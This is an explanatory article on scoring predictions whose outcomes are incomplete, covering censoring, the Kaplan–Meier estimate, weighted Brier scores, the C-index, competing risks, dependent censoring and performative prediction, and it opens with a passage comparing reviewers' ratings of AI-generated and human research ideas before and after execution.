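The AI's ideas lost 1.98 points, but the human ideas also lost 0.63, perhaps because reviewers are harsher on a finished paper than on a proposal. The difference between the two drops, 1.35 points, is therefore the better estimate of how much the reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas relative to human ones. This difference was statistically significant, as were the corresponding differences for novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness.

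The human ideas had higher final scores, but the study doesn't establish that they were better. With one average score per idea, none of the differences was significant. Some were significant when Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, but that overstates the evidence because four or five reviews of one project aren't independent. They acknowledged that they didn't have enough data to confirm their preregistered hypothesis that human and AI ideas would differ in their final scores.

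People working on AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. This might have lowered the scores, although reviewers found the code equally good and the projects equally faithful to the original ideas. The final scores were also still opinions, since reviewers could see whether a method had worked in the experiments but not whether other researchers would later find it useful.

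The ratings before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. The AI's ideas that had seemed most exciting on paper even tended to score lower on excitement afterwards. If this holds elsewhere, laboratories that test only the top of a ranked list are discarding many ideas that are just as good. The size of the gap may differ for newer systems, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. Measuring it again in the same way would take another 4,400 hours of researchers' time and about $123,000 at the rates Si and colleagues paid, before computing costs.

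## Scoring predictions when some outcomes have not yet happened

A study that follows patients for years usually ends with some outcomes missing, because some patients have moved away and many others are still well. Waiting for the last patient's outcome could take decades. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, lets evaluators score predictions earlier, from incomplete records. The event can be a death, a relapse, a loan default or the failure of a hard drive.

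### What a study observes

Let $T$ be the time from the prediction to the event, and let $C$, the censoring time, be the time from the prediction to the end of the person's follow-up. The study observes only the smaller of the two,

$$Y=\min(T,C),$$

and which of them it was. An indicator $\delta$ is 1 if the event came first and 0 if follow-up ended first, in which case the record is censored.

If the horizon is three years, we know the outcome of a patient who died in the first year, and of one who was still under observation after three. But if a patient left the study after two years without an event, we know only that $T$ is greater than 2, not whether it is greater than 3.

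### Two shortcuts that bias the score

Dropping patients with unknown outcomes or counting them as event-free gives wrong answers, even when the outcomes are missing for reasons unrelated to health.

Suppose a study enrols 1,000 people. A tenth of them have a heart attack in their first year and another tenth in their second, so the true two-year risk is 20%. Half of them join at the start, and the study follows them for two years. The other half join a year later, so the study ends after their first year. The early joiners have 100 heart attacks. The late joiners have 50 during the study, and the records of the other 450 are censored.

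A model that gives everyone a 20% risk is correct, and its Brier score would be 0.16 with complete records. The table shows the result of each shortcut.

| Treatment of the 450 | Apparent risk | Score of a model that says 20% | Score of a model that says the apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 150/550 = 27% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| Counted as event-free | 150/1,000 = 15% | 0.130 | 0.128 |

In both cases a wrong model scores better than the correct one. Dropping people exaggerates the risk because late joiners are included only if they have a heart attack. Counting the 450 as event-free understates the risk because some of them will have a heart attack in their second year. A larger study would still have both biases.

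### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids both errors by using each person's record for as long as it lasts. At each time $t_j$ when someone has an event, let $n_j$ be the number of people still under observation just before, and $d_j$ the number who have the event. The estimated probability of remaining event-free beyond time $t$ is the product

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

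In the heart attack study, 900 of the 1,000 people get through the first year. Only 450 of them, all early joiners, are still under observation in the second year, and 400 of those get through it. If we treat each year as one step, the estimated chance of getting through both years is $0.9\times 400/450=0.8$, which gives the correct risk of 20%. The late joiners count only towards the first factor.

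This works because the late joiners had the same prospects as the early ones. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate survival models, calls this random censoring, meaning that people whose follow-up ends are representative of those who remain. A weaker condition, which it calls independent censoring, requires this only within each group of people with the same recorded characteristics. For example, older patients might leave a study earlier and also die earlier, but within each age group those who leave have the same prospects as those who stay. Neither condition holds if people leave because they feel themselves getting worse and nobody records that.

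### Weighting the Brier score

Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, credit the standard remedy to Graf and colleagues (1999) and Gerds and Schumacher (2006). The evaluator gives the known outcomes extra weight instead of guessing the missing ones. If only half the people could have been observed at two years, each known two-year outcome counts double.

Let $G(u)$ be the probability that a person's follow-up lasts beyond time $u$, and $G(u^-)$ the probability that it lasts at least until $u$. Let $\pi_i$ be the predicted probability that person $i$ will be event-free at the horizon $t$. The Brier score with inverse probability of censoring weights is

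$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi_i^2\,\mathbf 1\{Y_i\le t,\ \delta_i=1\}}{G(Y_i^-)}+\frac{(1-\pi_i)^2\,\mathbf 1\{Y_i>t\}}{G(t)}\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The left-hand term covers people who had the event by the horizon, and the right-hand term covers people who were still event-free and under observation after it. Anyone whose follow-up ended earlier without an event contributes nothing.

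The weights cancel the effect of censoring on average. A person whose event happens at time $u$ has a probability $G(u^-)$ of still being under observation then, and if she is, her squared error gets a weight of $1/G(u^-)$. The product is 1, so her expected contribution is the same as if the study had followed everyone. For a person who is event-free at the horizon, $G(t)$ and $1/G(t)$ cancel in the same way. If $S_i$ is the person's true probability of being event-free at $t$, her expected contribution is therefore

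$$\pi_i^2(1-S_i)+(1-\pi_i)^2S_i.$$

This is also her expected contribution to the ordinary Brier score, so the weighted score is proper too. The argument holds only if $G(t)$ is above zero, because no weight can make up for people the study had no chance of following to the horizon.

The evaluator rarely knows $G$, so Graf and colleagues proposed estimating it with the Kaplan–Meier method, counting the end of follow-up, rather than the outcome, as the event.

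#### Five patients

The following example uses a three-year horizon.

| Patient | What happened | Predicted survival | Squared error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Event at year 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| B | Follow-up ended at year 2 | 0.8 | unknown | 0 |
| C | Event at year 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 4/3 |
| D | Event-free past year 3 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 4/3 |
| E | Event-free past year 3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 4/3 |

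Just before year 2, four patients were still under observation. One of the four left, so $G$ falls from 1 to 3/4. Patient A had the event before that and keeps a weight of 1. Patients C, D and E get $1/(3/4)=4/3$. The weights add up to five, as if B's share had gone in equal parts to the three patients who were still under observation when B left. The score is

$$\frac{1\times0.04+\tfrac43(0.16+0.04+0.01)}{5}=0.064.$$

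Dropping B would give 0.0625, and calling B a survivor would give 0.058. These differences are too small to matter with five patients, but the heart attack study shows that such differences can change which model scores better. In that study, each of the 450 second-year outcomes gets a weight of 2, and the correct model scores 0.16, as it should.

The prediction for B has no effect on the weighted score, which would still be 0.064 if the model had given B a survival probability of 0.1. The method works in large studies because other patients resemble B, and the model's predictions for them affect the score.

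#### Choosing the weights

A single Kaplan–Meier curve for $G$ assumes that everyone is equally likely to remain under observation. If older patients tend to leave early, the evaluator should estimate $G$ from each person's characteristics. These estimates can be very small, and one patient with a weight of 500 could dominate the score. Kvamme and Borgan therefore set a maximum weight, such as 100, which makes the score more stable but slightly biased. They also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people, $n$, because weights from these more flexible models needn't add up to $n$.

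These choices give the evaluator some influence over the result. Kvamme and Borgan argue that if the score changes substantially with the estimate of $G$, the score's validity is doubtful. An evaluator can at least check for this by reporting the score under two or three reasonable estimates.

### When the study's end date fixes the censoring time

In administrative censoring, follow-up ends for everyone on a date set by the study, so each person's censoring time is known, even if they had the event. The weighted score can still fail in this case.

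In the heart attack study, an evaluator might include the joining date among the characteristics used to estimate $G$. Follow-up was certain to reach two years for early joiners and certain to end sooner for late joiners. Every known outcome therefore gets a weight of 1, and the evaluator has in effect dropped the 450 again. The only late joiners left in the score are the 50 who had heart attacks, so a model can improve its score by predicting a heart attack for every late joiner. Kvamme and Borgan prove more generally that the best-scoring predicted survival is zero for anyone whose follow-up was due to end before the horizon. The same problem can arise when the joining date isn't in the data, because other characteristics may reveal it.

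Kvamme and Borgan encountered the problem in data from KKBox, a music streaming service. The task was to predict whether customers would still subscribe a given number of days after first signing up, and the records stopped on 29 January 2017. They compared a model that handled censoring properly with a set of simple classifiers, each trained after dropping customers whose records ended too early to show the outcome. Dropping those customers made the classifiers overestimate how many would leave, but with Kaplan–Meier weights the classifiers still scored better at long horizons. Estimating $G$ from customers' characteristics instead gave the first model the better score at most horizons, though not at the longest ones. Kvamme and Borgan attribute the classifiers' remaining lead to administrative censoring, which is plausible, though the true probabilities for these customers are unknown.

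Their solution, the administrative Brier score, leaves out everyone whose follow-up was due to end before the horizon, including those who had the event. In the heart attack study, that leaves the 500 early joiners and their 100 heart attacks, so the apparent risk is 20% and the correct model scores 0.16. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate $G$. But the evaluator discards 50 heart attacks, and the score measures only how well the model did for early joiners. The method also requires a known censoring time for everybody, so it can't handle people who drop out unexpectedly.

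### The concordance index

The most common measure in survival analysis is the concordance index, or C-index, which extends the c statistic to event times. It uses only the order of the predicted probabilities. In Harrell's version, two patients form a comparable pair if one had the event while the other was still under observation. The index is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk.

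The five patients form ten pairs, of which six are comparable. Patient A had the earliest event, so A is comparable with each of the other four, and patient C is comparable with D and E. B and C aren't comparable, because B may have had the event before or after C. The model ranked all six comparable pairs correctly, so its C-index is 1, the highest possible score.

Dividing every predicted risk by ten lowers patient A's risk from 80% to 8% and patient C's from 60% to 6%. The C-index stays the same, as it does under any change that keeps the risks in the same order. But the weighted Brier score rises from 0.064 to 0.405, which is much worse than the score for predicting 50% for everyone.

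Real models can show a similar gap. *Let the Experts Speak* (Morrill, Puli and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in about 40,000 intensive-care patients. A random survival forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, had a C-index of 0.83, against 0.88 for a neural network. At the latest of three time points, the forest's Brier score was 0.811 and the neural network's was 0.039. A score as bad as the forest's may reflect a fault in how the software produced the probabilities rather than a weakness of the method. In either case, the C-index alone would have given little reason to suspect a problem.

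#### Harrell's version and Uno's

Harrell's index leaves out every pair in which the shorter follow-up ended without an event. *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models* explains that this biases the index even when censoring is independent of the outcome. Late events are underrepresented because many patients have left the study by then.

Uno's version corrects for this by giving each comparable pair a weight of $1/G(Y_i)^2$, where $Y_i$ is the time of the earlier event. $G$ is squared because both patients had to remain under observation until then. In the five-patient example, each pair in which A had the earlier event has a weight of 1, and each pair in which C did has a weight of $(4/3)^2\approx1.78$. Suppose the model had wrongly given D a higher risk than C. Harrell's index would be 5/6, or 0.83, while Uno's would be 0.76, because the mistake was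 in one of the more heavily weighted pairs. Uno's index also needs a cut-off time, and its standard error can be large if few patients have events or remain under observation beyond it.

Neither version makes it safe to compare studies of different lengths. A blood marker measured today may predict relapses next year better than relapses in ten years. Brentnall and Cuzick (2016), in *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data*, point out that when a marker's predictive strength changes over time, the usual estimates depend on the length of follow-up. The same marker could get a higher C-index in a two-year study than in a ten-year one.

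### Calibration at a horizon

To check calibration when some records are censored, an evaluator can group people by predicted risk and use the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the share of each group that had the event by the horizon.

D-calibration tests the whole predicted survival curve. If the curves are right, a tenth of people should have the event while their predicted survival is between 100% and 90%, another tenth while between 90% and 80%, and so on. The test gives a p-value, which depends on the number of people as well as the size of the errors.

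da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, a study from July 2026, provide a good example of the difference. They reproduced three published survival models from outside medicine, one of which predicts hard-drive failures. It had a C-index of 0.96, and D-calibration rejected its probabilities with a p-value of about $10^{-136}$. The errors at fixed horizons were much less dramatic.

| Horizon | Predicted failures | Observed failures |
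|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 24 months | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 36 months | 12.4% | 14.6% |

A manager who ordered spare drives from the 12-month prediction would face over a third more failures than she had planned for. If she only wanted to know which drives to replace first, the errors wouldn't matter.

These figures may not apply to other drives. da Silva and Alvares measured calibration on the same drives they had used to fit the model. They tried to run a separate test, but the refitted model didn't converge. Following the original study, they also included failed drives of any age, but healthy drives only if they were more than seven years old. This selects healthy drives partly by the outcome being predicted, which probably makes the ranking easier. When da Silva and Alvares removed three measurements related to age and use, the C-index fell from 0.96 to 0.87.

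### Competing risks

A competing event makes the event of interest impossible. Someone who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer, and a borrower who repays a loan early can't default on it. Evaluators often treat competing events as censoring, which overstates the risk.

Suppose a lender makes 100 loans. Fifty borrowers repay in full after six months, and ten of the other 50 default in the ninth month. If the early repayments are treated as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the default risk is 10/50, or 20%, even though only 10% of the loans defaulted. The method in effect applies the default rate of the remaining borrowers to the 50 who had already repaid.

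The Aalen–Johansen estimator treats early repayment as a final outcome. At each time, it multiplies the probability that a loan is still outstanding by the share of outstanding loans that default, then adds up the results. In this example, the total is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, which matches the share of loans that actually defaulted.

Da Silva and Alvares analysed data from the lending platform Bondora and estimated a 12-month default risk of 22.2% when they counted early repayment as censoring and 20.0% when they used the Aalen–Johansen estimator. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for the safest credit rating to 3.9 for the riskiest. They compared two ways of calculating the observed risk and not the model's predictions, so the gap isn't evidence that the published loan model was wrong. But an evaluator who used the 22.2% figure to check calibration would penalise a model that correctly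 predicted 20%.

The gap could be far larger over long periods. Lillelund and colleagues cite a 23-year study of prostate cancer in which roughly 68–80% of the men did not die of the disease and were therefore counted as censored. Many of them presumably died of something else in that time.

### The case against relying on the C-index

Lillelund and colleagues argue that researchers use the C-index for claims it can't support. They reviewed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 that built and tested survival models. Harrell's C-index appeared in 62 papers and Uno's in seven. Twenty-six reported a weighted Brier score and nine reported D-calibration. Lillelund and colleagues judged that about 72% of the papers fell short, either because their measures didn't fit their stated aims or because they neither justified their assumptions about censoring nor corrected for it.

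Fewer than 72% of papers measured the wrong thing, because that figure includes papers that met one of the two criteria, such as those that wanted to rank patients and did measure ranking, but used Harrell's index without discussing censoring. The judgments also contain at least one inconsistency. The main text criticises a 2024 study by Zisser and Aran for using only Harrell's index, but the appendix says that the study also measured the error in its predicted times. The counts of which measures the papers used are more reliable than the judgments, and they show that few papers in this sample tested calibration directly.

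Lillelund and colleagues also tested Cox models, the standard regression method for survival times, on simulated data for which they knew every true event time. They changed only how records became censored, and about 70% were censored in each case. With random censoring, the C-index calculated from the true times was 0.634, and the integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over the study period, was 0.090. With the most strongly dependent censoring they tried, the C-index fell only to 0.609, but the integrated Brier score rose to 0.245.

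The model had learned from misleading records, and its probabilities became much worse while its ranking hardly changed. These scores used the true event times, so a failure to correct for censoring doesn't explain the difference. Scores calculated from censored records became increasingly biased and sometimes improved while the true performance was getting worse.

Bias can make a comparison between two models unfair even when both face the same data. In the KKBox example, the bias favoured the classifiers that had made the same mistake in training. The choice of software can also affect scores. In one of the simulated settings with dependent censoring, da Silva and Alvares found that Uno's index was too high by 0.135 in one software library and by 0.066 in another.

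The reproduction of published models only partly supports the critics. In the loan data, a Cox model had a slightly higher C-index than a more complex model (0.656 to 0.650) but a worse integrated Brier score (0.547 to 0.481). With only two models, this difference in ranking wasn't statistically significant. Both Brier scores are also so poor that the probabilities or the censoring weights need checking before anyone gives the result much weight. In the other two datasets, both measures ranked the models in the same order.

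The third published model predicted when users would stop taking part in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In the version that da Silva and Alvares examined most closely, the Brier score worsened from 0.163 at 12 months to 0.194 at 36 months. The single C-index of 0.70 for the whole period couldn't show this change. But a reference forecast that gave every user the same Kaplan–Meier probability also worsened, from 0.189 to 0.226. The model's error was about 14% lower than the reference's at 12 months and 15% lower at 36, so the later horizon was harder to predict, but the model kept its advantage. Da Silva and Alvares acknowledge that three models are too few to show how common these problems are.

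### What the C-index is good for

The C-index suits decisions that depend only on the order of the risks. If a hospital has ten places in a monitoring programme and forty eligible patients, it needs to know which ten are at greatest risk, and dividing everyone's predicted risk by ten wouldn't change the list. Lillelund and colleagues recommend ranking measures for decisions like this. But a doctor who offers a drug to everyone with a risk above 10% needs accurate probabilities as well.

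A good C-index can also show that a badly calibrated model is worth recalibrating. Cao and Tian (2026), in *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction*, used data from UK Biobank, whose volunteers have lower mortality than the general population, to help predict deaths among 1,126 people with reduced kidney function in a clinical trial. Their method includes shifting all the predicted risks up or down together, on the log-odds scale, until the total matches the deaths observed in the new group. This changes the level of the risks but not their order, so the C-index stays the same. The adjustment still needs outcomes from the new group. The trial had recorded 67 deaths by 36 months, enough to estimate the overall death rate with a standard error of about 12% of its value, but too few to check the predictions in many risk groups.

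## When the missing outcomes are not missing by chance

The corrections in the previous section use people who stay in a study to represent similar people who leave. They fail if those who leave are sicker or healthier than their records show, a problem statisticians call dependent censoring. A common cause is loss to follow-up, when researchers can no longer trace a person and so never learn the outcome.

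A clinic can mistake a death for a missed appointment. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* followed 410 patients who had started antiretroviral treatment for HIV. The records showed 29 deaths and 68 patients the clinic had lost track of. The researchers phoned these patients or visited their homes and found that at least 40 had died, half within about seven weeks of starting treatment. This raised the number of known deaths from 29 to 69, or from 7% to 17% of all patients.

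Before the tracing, 29 (8.5%) of the 342 patients who hadn't disappeared had died. At that rate, about six of the missing patients would have died.

An error of this size can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model gave every patient a 17% risk of death and another gave everyone 8.5%. On the 342 patients, their Brier scores are 0.085 and 0.078, so the second looks better. On all 410, counting as alive the 22 who were never traced, the scores are 0.140 and 0.147, and the first is better. Weighting the known outcomes wouldn't have prevented this, because patients still in care would have stood in for those who had died.

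People who drop out of a study aren't always worse off than those who stay. *Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* used 15 studies of HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and found that missing patients had lower mortality in programmes that lost a larger share of their patients. One plausible reason is that missing patients have often died when a programme loses few people, while most have moved or changed clinics when it loses many. An evaluator therefore can't apply the same correction to every study.

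Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, recommend testing a model twice, with and without the lost patients. The first test counts lost patients as event-free unless the records show an event. If the results differ, the missing outcomes matter. But they can matter even if the results are similar. Before the HIV patients were traced, the two tests would have used death rates of 7.1% and 8.5%, both about half the true rate.

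### Why the records can't settle the matter

The clinic's records before tracing would have looked the same if only six of the 68 missing patients had died. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. He studied competing causes of death, where we can't observe when someone who died of one cause would have died of another. Similarly, when someone drops out, we can't observe when the event happens to them.

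For any pattern of events and dropouts that a study records, some pair of independent event and dropout times would produce exactly that pattern, and so would many dependent pairs. A good fit to the data is therefore no evidence that censoring is independent.

Tsiatis gave an example that also works with dropout as the second cause. Let the probability that the event comes after $t_1$ and dropout after $t_2$ be

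$$\exp(-0.1t_1-0.2t_2-0.02t_1t_2).$$

The last term makes the two times dependent. Setting $t_2=0$ gives the true probability of being event-free at time $t$, which is $e^{-0.1t}$, or 37% at $t=10$. An analyst who assumed independence would estimate it as $e^{-(0.1t+0.01t^2)}$, or 14%, even with unlimited data. The estimate is too low because people who would have had late events tend to leave early.

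A larger study can make matters worse by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong value. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, simulated studies in which 30% of people left before the horizon, and scored the true model with the usual weights. With strong dependence of the same kind, the 95% confidence interval contained the true score in 64% of studies of 250 people but only 12% of studies of 1,000.

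*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which recorded characteristics overcome Tsiatis's result. But the analyst must assume the characteristics affect event times in a particular way, such as by multiplying the risk by the same factor at every moment.

### Modelling the dropout

One response is to record whatever makes people leave and use it in the weights. *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (Farahmand, Lopez-Mendez and colleagues, 2026) does this for net benefit, a measure of how useful a model is for choosing whom to treat. Net benefit rises when the model selects patients who would have the event and falls when it selects others. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 20%, four unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful one.

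In simulations by Farahmand and colleagues, two characteristics raised both the risk of the event and the chance of dropping out. The standard method underestimated net benefit by up to 58%, while weights based on both characteristics kept the error within 4%. They then reanalysed a German breast cancer study. At some risk thresholds, the standard method favoured using a model to decide who should get intensified treatment, while the new weights favoured treating everyone. We would expect this change if patients heading for a relapse had been more likely to leave the study, because recording too few relapses makes treatment look less worthwhile. But we can't tell from the reanalysis which recommendation was right, because the missing outcomes are still unknown.

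These weights still fail if patients leave because of a decline that nobody recorded, which the simulations ruled out by design.

Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, tested such weights on partly simulated versions of 12 real datasets, for which they knew every event time. Compared with ordinary Kaplan–Meier weights, weights based on characteristics reduced the average error in the integrated Brier score by up to 8%. When only a random quarter of the characteristics was available, these weights increased the error by 2%.

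### Assuming a form of dependence

Lillelund and colleagues propose a different method, the dependent Brier score. It uses a copula, a formula that links the distribution of event times to the distribution of dropout times. The strength of this link is often expressed as Kendall's tau. A tau of 0.5 means that if we pick two patients at random, there is a 75% chance that the one who would drop out first would also have the event first.

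The method estimates a survival curve under the chosen copula. It then assigns each lost patient the average event time of people who were still event-free when that patient left. Patients who left early get less weight because their event times are harder to guess.

In the five-patient example from the previous section, patient B left after two years, and the model had predicted an 80% chance that B would be event-free at three years. One of the five had already had the event when B left, so B gets a weight of 0.2. The choice of copula can determine whether the method places B's event before or after year 3. The score is 0.090 if the event is placed before year 3 and 0.061 if it is placed after.

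On the 12 datasets, the dependent score was on average 12–16% closer to the true score than the usual weighted score. This is a modest gain. With all the characteristics available, for example, the average error fell from 0.101 to 0.089.

The dependent score was also worse at choosing between models. Lillelund and colleagues used each score to rank five models, then checked how often its top three included at least two of the true top three. The usual score's did in 448 of 480 trials (93%) and the dependent score's in 382 (80%). Three models chosen at random would meet this standard 70% of the time. The usual score can rank models well despite its bias if the bias affects them all about equally.

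Lillelund and colleagues estimate the strength of dependence from the data, but Tsiatis's result means this estimate relies on the assumed shapes of the distributions. They recommend also trying several plausible copulas and strengths as a sensitivity analysis. If model X beats model Y at every tau from 0 to 0.6, the evaluator doesn't need to know the true value. If the ranking reverses at 0.2, somebody who knows why patients left has to judge whether a dependence that strong is likely.

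### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing

Komiyama and Matsuda instead ask how low and how high the score could be, whatever happened to the people who left. Let $\hat S_i$ be the predicted probability that person $i$ is event-free at the horizon. Their squared error is $(1-\hat S_i)^2$ if they are event-free and $\hat S_i^2$ if they aren't, and the two differ by $|1-2\hat S_i|$. The gap between the lowest and highest possible Brier scores is therefore

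$$\frac1n\sum_{i\text{ censored before the horizon}}|1-2\hat S_i|.$$

In the five-patient example, only B's outcome is missing. The other four squared errors add up to 0.25. If B was event-free at three years, the score is $(0.25+0.04)/5=0.058$, and if not, it is $(0.25+0.64)/5=0.178$. The usual weighted score of 0.064 is near the bottom of this range.

If the model had assigned 50% to B, its score would be 0.1 however B turned out. A vague model can therefore have narrower bounds on its score than a confident one without being any better.

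The bounds on the integrated Brier score also use the fact that nobody can have the event by year 2 and be event-free at year 3. Taking the worst case separately at each time might combine outcomes that can't occur together, which would make the upper bound too high.

#### Comparing two models

The same outcomes are missing for both models, so a comparison between them is less uncertain than either score. Suppose a second model gave B a 70% chance of being event-free. If B was event-free, the first model's squared error for B is lower by 0.05 (0.04 against 0.09). If B had the event, the first model's error is higher by 0.15 (0.64 against 0.49). The difference can therefore vary by only 0.20. Subtracting the models' separate bounds for B would give a range of 1.0, because it would allow B to be event-free for one model and not for the other.

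Komiyama and Matsuda compared a Cox model, a random survival forest and a neural network called DeepSurv on each of three datasets. The table shows the integrated Brier scores for DeepSurv, which they had picked as the likely best model using separate data.

| Event | Censored before the horizon | Usual score | Bounds | Model comparisons supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed person finds a full-time job | 56.3% | 0.154 | 0.139–0.290 | 0 of 3 |
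| Customer leaves KKBox | 22.4% | 0.107 | 0.095–0.165 | 0 of 3 |
| Borrower repays a mortgage early | 0.4% | 0.151 | 0.151–0.152 | 3 of 3 |

Only the mortgage data supported the usual ranking without an assumption about censoring. The other two rankings may still be right, since the bounds show only that some possible values of the missing outcomes would reverse them.

### When assumptions are worth their price

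Bounds that include zero can still help someone choose between models. In the KKBox data, the forest's score minus DeepSurv's could be anywhere from −0.0012 to 0.0144, before allowing for sampling error. Lower scores are better, so choosing DeepSurv over the forest could improve the score by up to 0.0144 and worsen it by at most 0.0012. In the unemployment data, the range was −0.0158 to 0.0141, which favours neither model.

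As a rough guide, each missing person widens the bounds on a difference by twice the gap between the two models' predictions for that person, divided by the number of people in the study. If 10% of outcomes are missing and the predictions for those people differ by 0.1, the bounds are 0.02 apart, however large the study is. The usual estimates for any two models in the three applications differed by at most about 0.011, so bounds that wide would often fail to show which model is better.

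An assumption is worth making when there is good reason to believe it and it narrows the range enough to matter. In the KKBox data, the customers with missing outcomes are those who joined later. It is reasonable to assume they behave much like earlier customers, unless the service or its prices changed. A similar assumption is harder to defend for the unemployment data, where people who took part-time jobs are treated as censored. Komiyama and Matsuda point out that these people may have had worse prospects of finding full-time work.

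A weaker assumption can be a good compromise. If $q$ is the probability that B had the event by year 3, the expected score in the five-patient example is $0.058+0.12q$. A doctor who knows why B left may be confident that $q$ is between 0.2 and 0.5. The expected score is then between 0.082 and 0.118, a range less than a third as wide as the original range.

### Finding the missing

Finding out what happened is usually better than choosing between methods of guessing. Before the tracing in the HIV study, the share of patients who had died could have been from 7% to 24%. Afterwards, with 22 patients still missing, it was between 17% and 22%.

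If tracing everyone would cost too much, researchers can trace a random sample. *Profiles of HIV Care Disruptions Among Adult Patients Lost to Follow-up* describes a project in Zambia that randomly selected 32 of 64 clinics, drew a random sample of the lost patients at those clinics, and searched for them in the community. If a study has lost 200 people, and researchers trace 50 of them at random and learn that 20 have died, they can estimate that about 80 of the 200 have died. Phoning the 50 who are easiest to reach would probably give too low a figure, because it would miss people who have died.

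Some people in the random sample will be impossible to find, and they may differ from the rest. The 22 patients still missing in the HIV study had started treatment with a median of 37 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre, compared with 98 for those alive and in care. In *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis*, a study in Malawi, researchers couldn't find one in six of the patients they tried to trace, probably in part because of wrong addresses, which nobody had checked at enrolment.

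Linking the study to a death registry or other health records avoids the search, but it covers only people whose records can be matched. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* found that, compared with patients still in care, mortality was higher among lost patients whom researchers had traced but lower among those linked to health records. The two groups of lost patients came from different parts of southern Africa, so the difference may reflect location rather than method. Checking a random sample of the unlinked patients by phone or in person would help show whom the registry misses.

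Researchers should also report how many people dropped out at each level of predicted risk. Many studies take one characteristic at a time and compare those who left with those who stayed. In *A prognostic model for failure and worsening after lumbar microdiscectomy*, a third of the patients dropped out within a year of back surgery, and they were younger and more likely to live alone than those who stayed. Readers can't easily tell from this whether the predictions that went unchecked were mostly high-risk or low-risk.

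Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk of an event for each of 100 patients and a 5% risk for each of another 100. In the high-risk group, 40 patients drop out and 36 of the remaining 60 have the event. In the low-risk group, five drop out and five of the remaining 95 have the event. Because the outcomes of the patients who dropped out are unknown, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 76% in the high-risk group and from 5% to 10% in the low-risk group. The study therefore tests the low-risk predictions fairly well and the high-risk ones hardly at all, a difference that can't be seen from the overall dropout rate of 22.5%.

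## When the judgment changes the outcome

Even researchers who trace every patient can misjudge a prediction if it changed how doctors treated those patients. Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it influences its own outcome. The idea is older than the term, and *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) traces it to economists writing in 1928 and 1961.

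In the self-defeating case, a warning leads people to prevent what it predicted. Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of a heart attack, which is correct if nobody treats them. Doctors give all of them a drug that halves the risk, and 20 have heart attacks. The model's estimate now appears to be twice as high as it should have been. Its Brier score is 0.20, which is worse than the 0.16 that an estimate of 20% would have scored.

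Acting on that comparison could be dangerous. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will learn to predict a 20% risk for these patients. If doctors give the drug only to people whose predicted risk is above 30%, they'll stop treating this group, and about 40 of the next 100 such patients will have heart attacks.

In the self-fulfilling case, acting on the prediction makes it come true. Suppose a model predicts that 100 comatose patients will die. Ten of them would recover if treatment continued, but doctors withdraw life support from all 100 because of the prediction, and all 100 die. The model gets a perfect score, and the ten mistakes don't show up in the records.

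### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

When the heart stops, the brain loses oxygen, and many resuscitated patients remain in a coma. According to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), US hospitals admit over 150,000 people a year after resuscitation, and around 70% of those who are initially comatose and need life support die in hospital. If doctors see no chance of awakening, most families choose to withdraw life support. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, 68 of 69 such patients died in hospital. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that if the prognosis was wrong in such a case, nobody can learn from the error.

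Doctors base the prognosis on signs of brain damage. These include missing eye reflexes, certain patterns of electrical activity on an EEG, no brain response when a nerve in the wrist is stimulated, a high blood level of NSE (an enzyme that injured nerve cells release), and swelling on a brain scan. To find out how reliable the signs are, researchers need patients who had them and stayed on life support anyway.

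#### Where withdrawal was rare

South Korea has such patients because its law prohibited active withdrawal of life support until February 2018, as *Different neuroprognostication thresholds of neuron-specific enolase* explains. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a Korean registry in which doctors had withdrawn life support from only 12 of 1,373 patients. It tested a European guideline that predicts a poor outcome if a patient has at least two of the signs.

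Of 660 patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day, 108 had a good outcome six months later. The guideline hadn't flagged any of them as likely to have a poor outcome. It had flagged 58.2% of the other 552, or about 321 people. If none of 321 flagged patients recovered, the true recovery rate among such patients is probably no more than about 1%. Single signs were less reliable. Among patients with good outcomes, a high NSE level wrongly flagged three of the 56 who had the blood test, and CT wrongly flagged nine of the 99 who had a scan.

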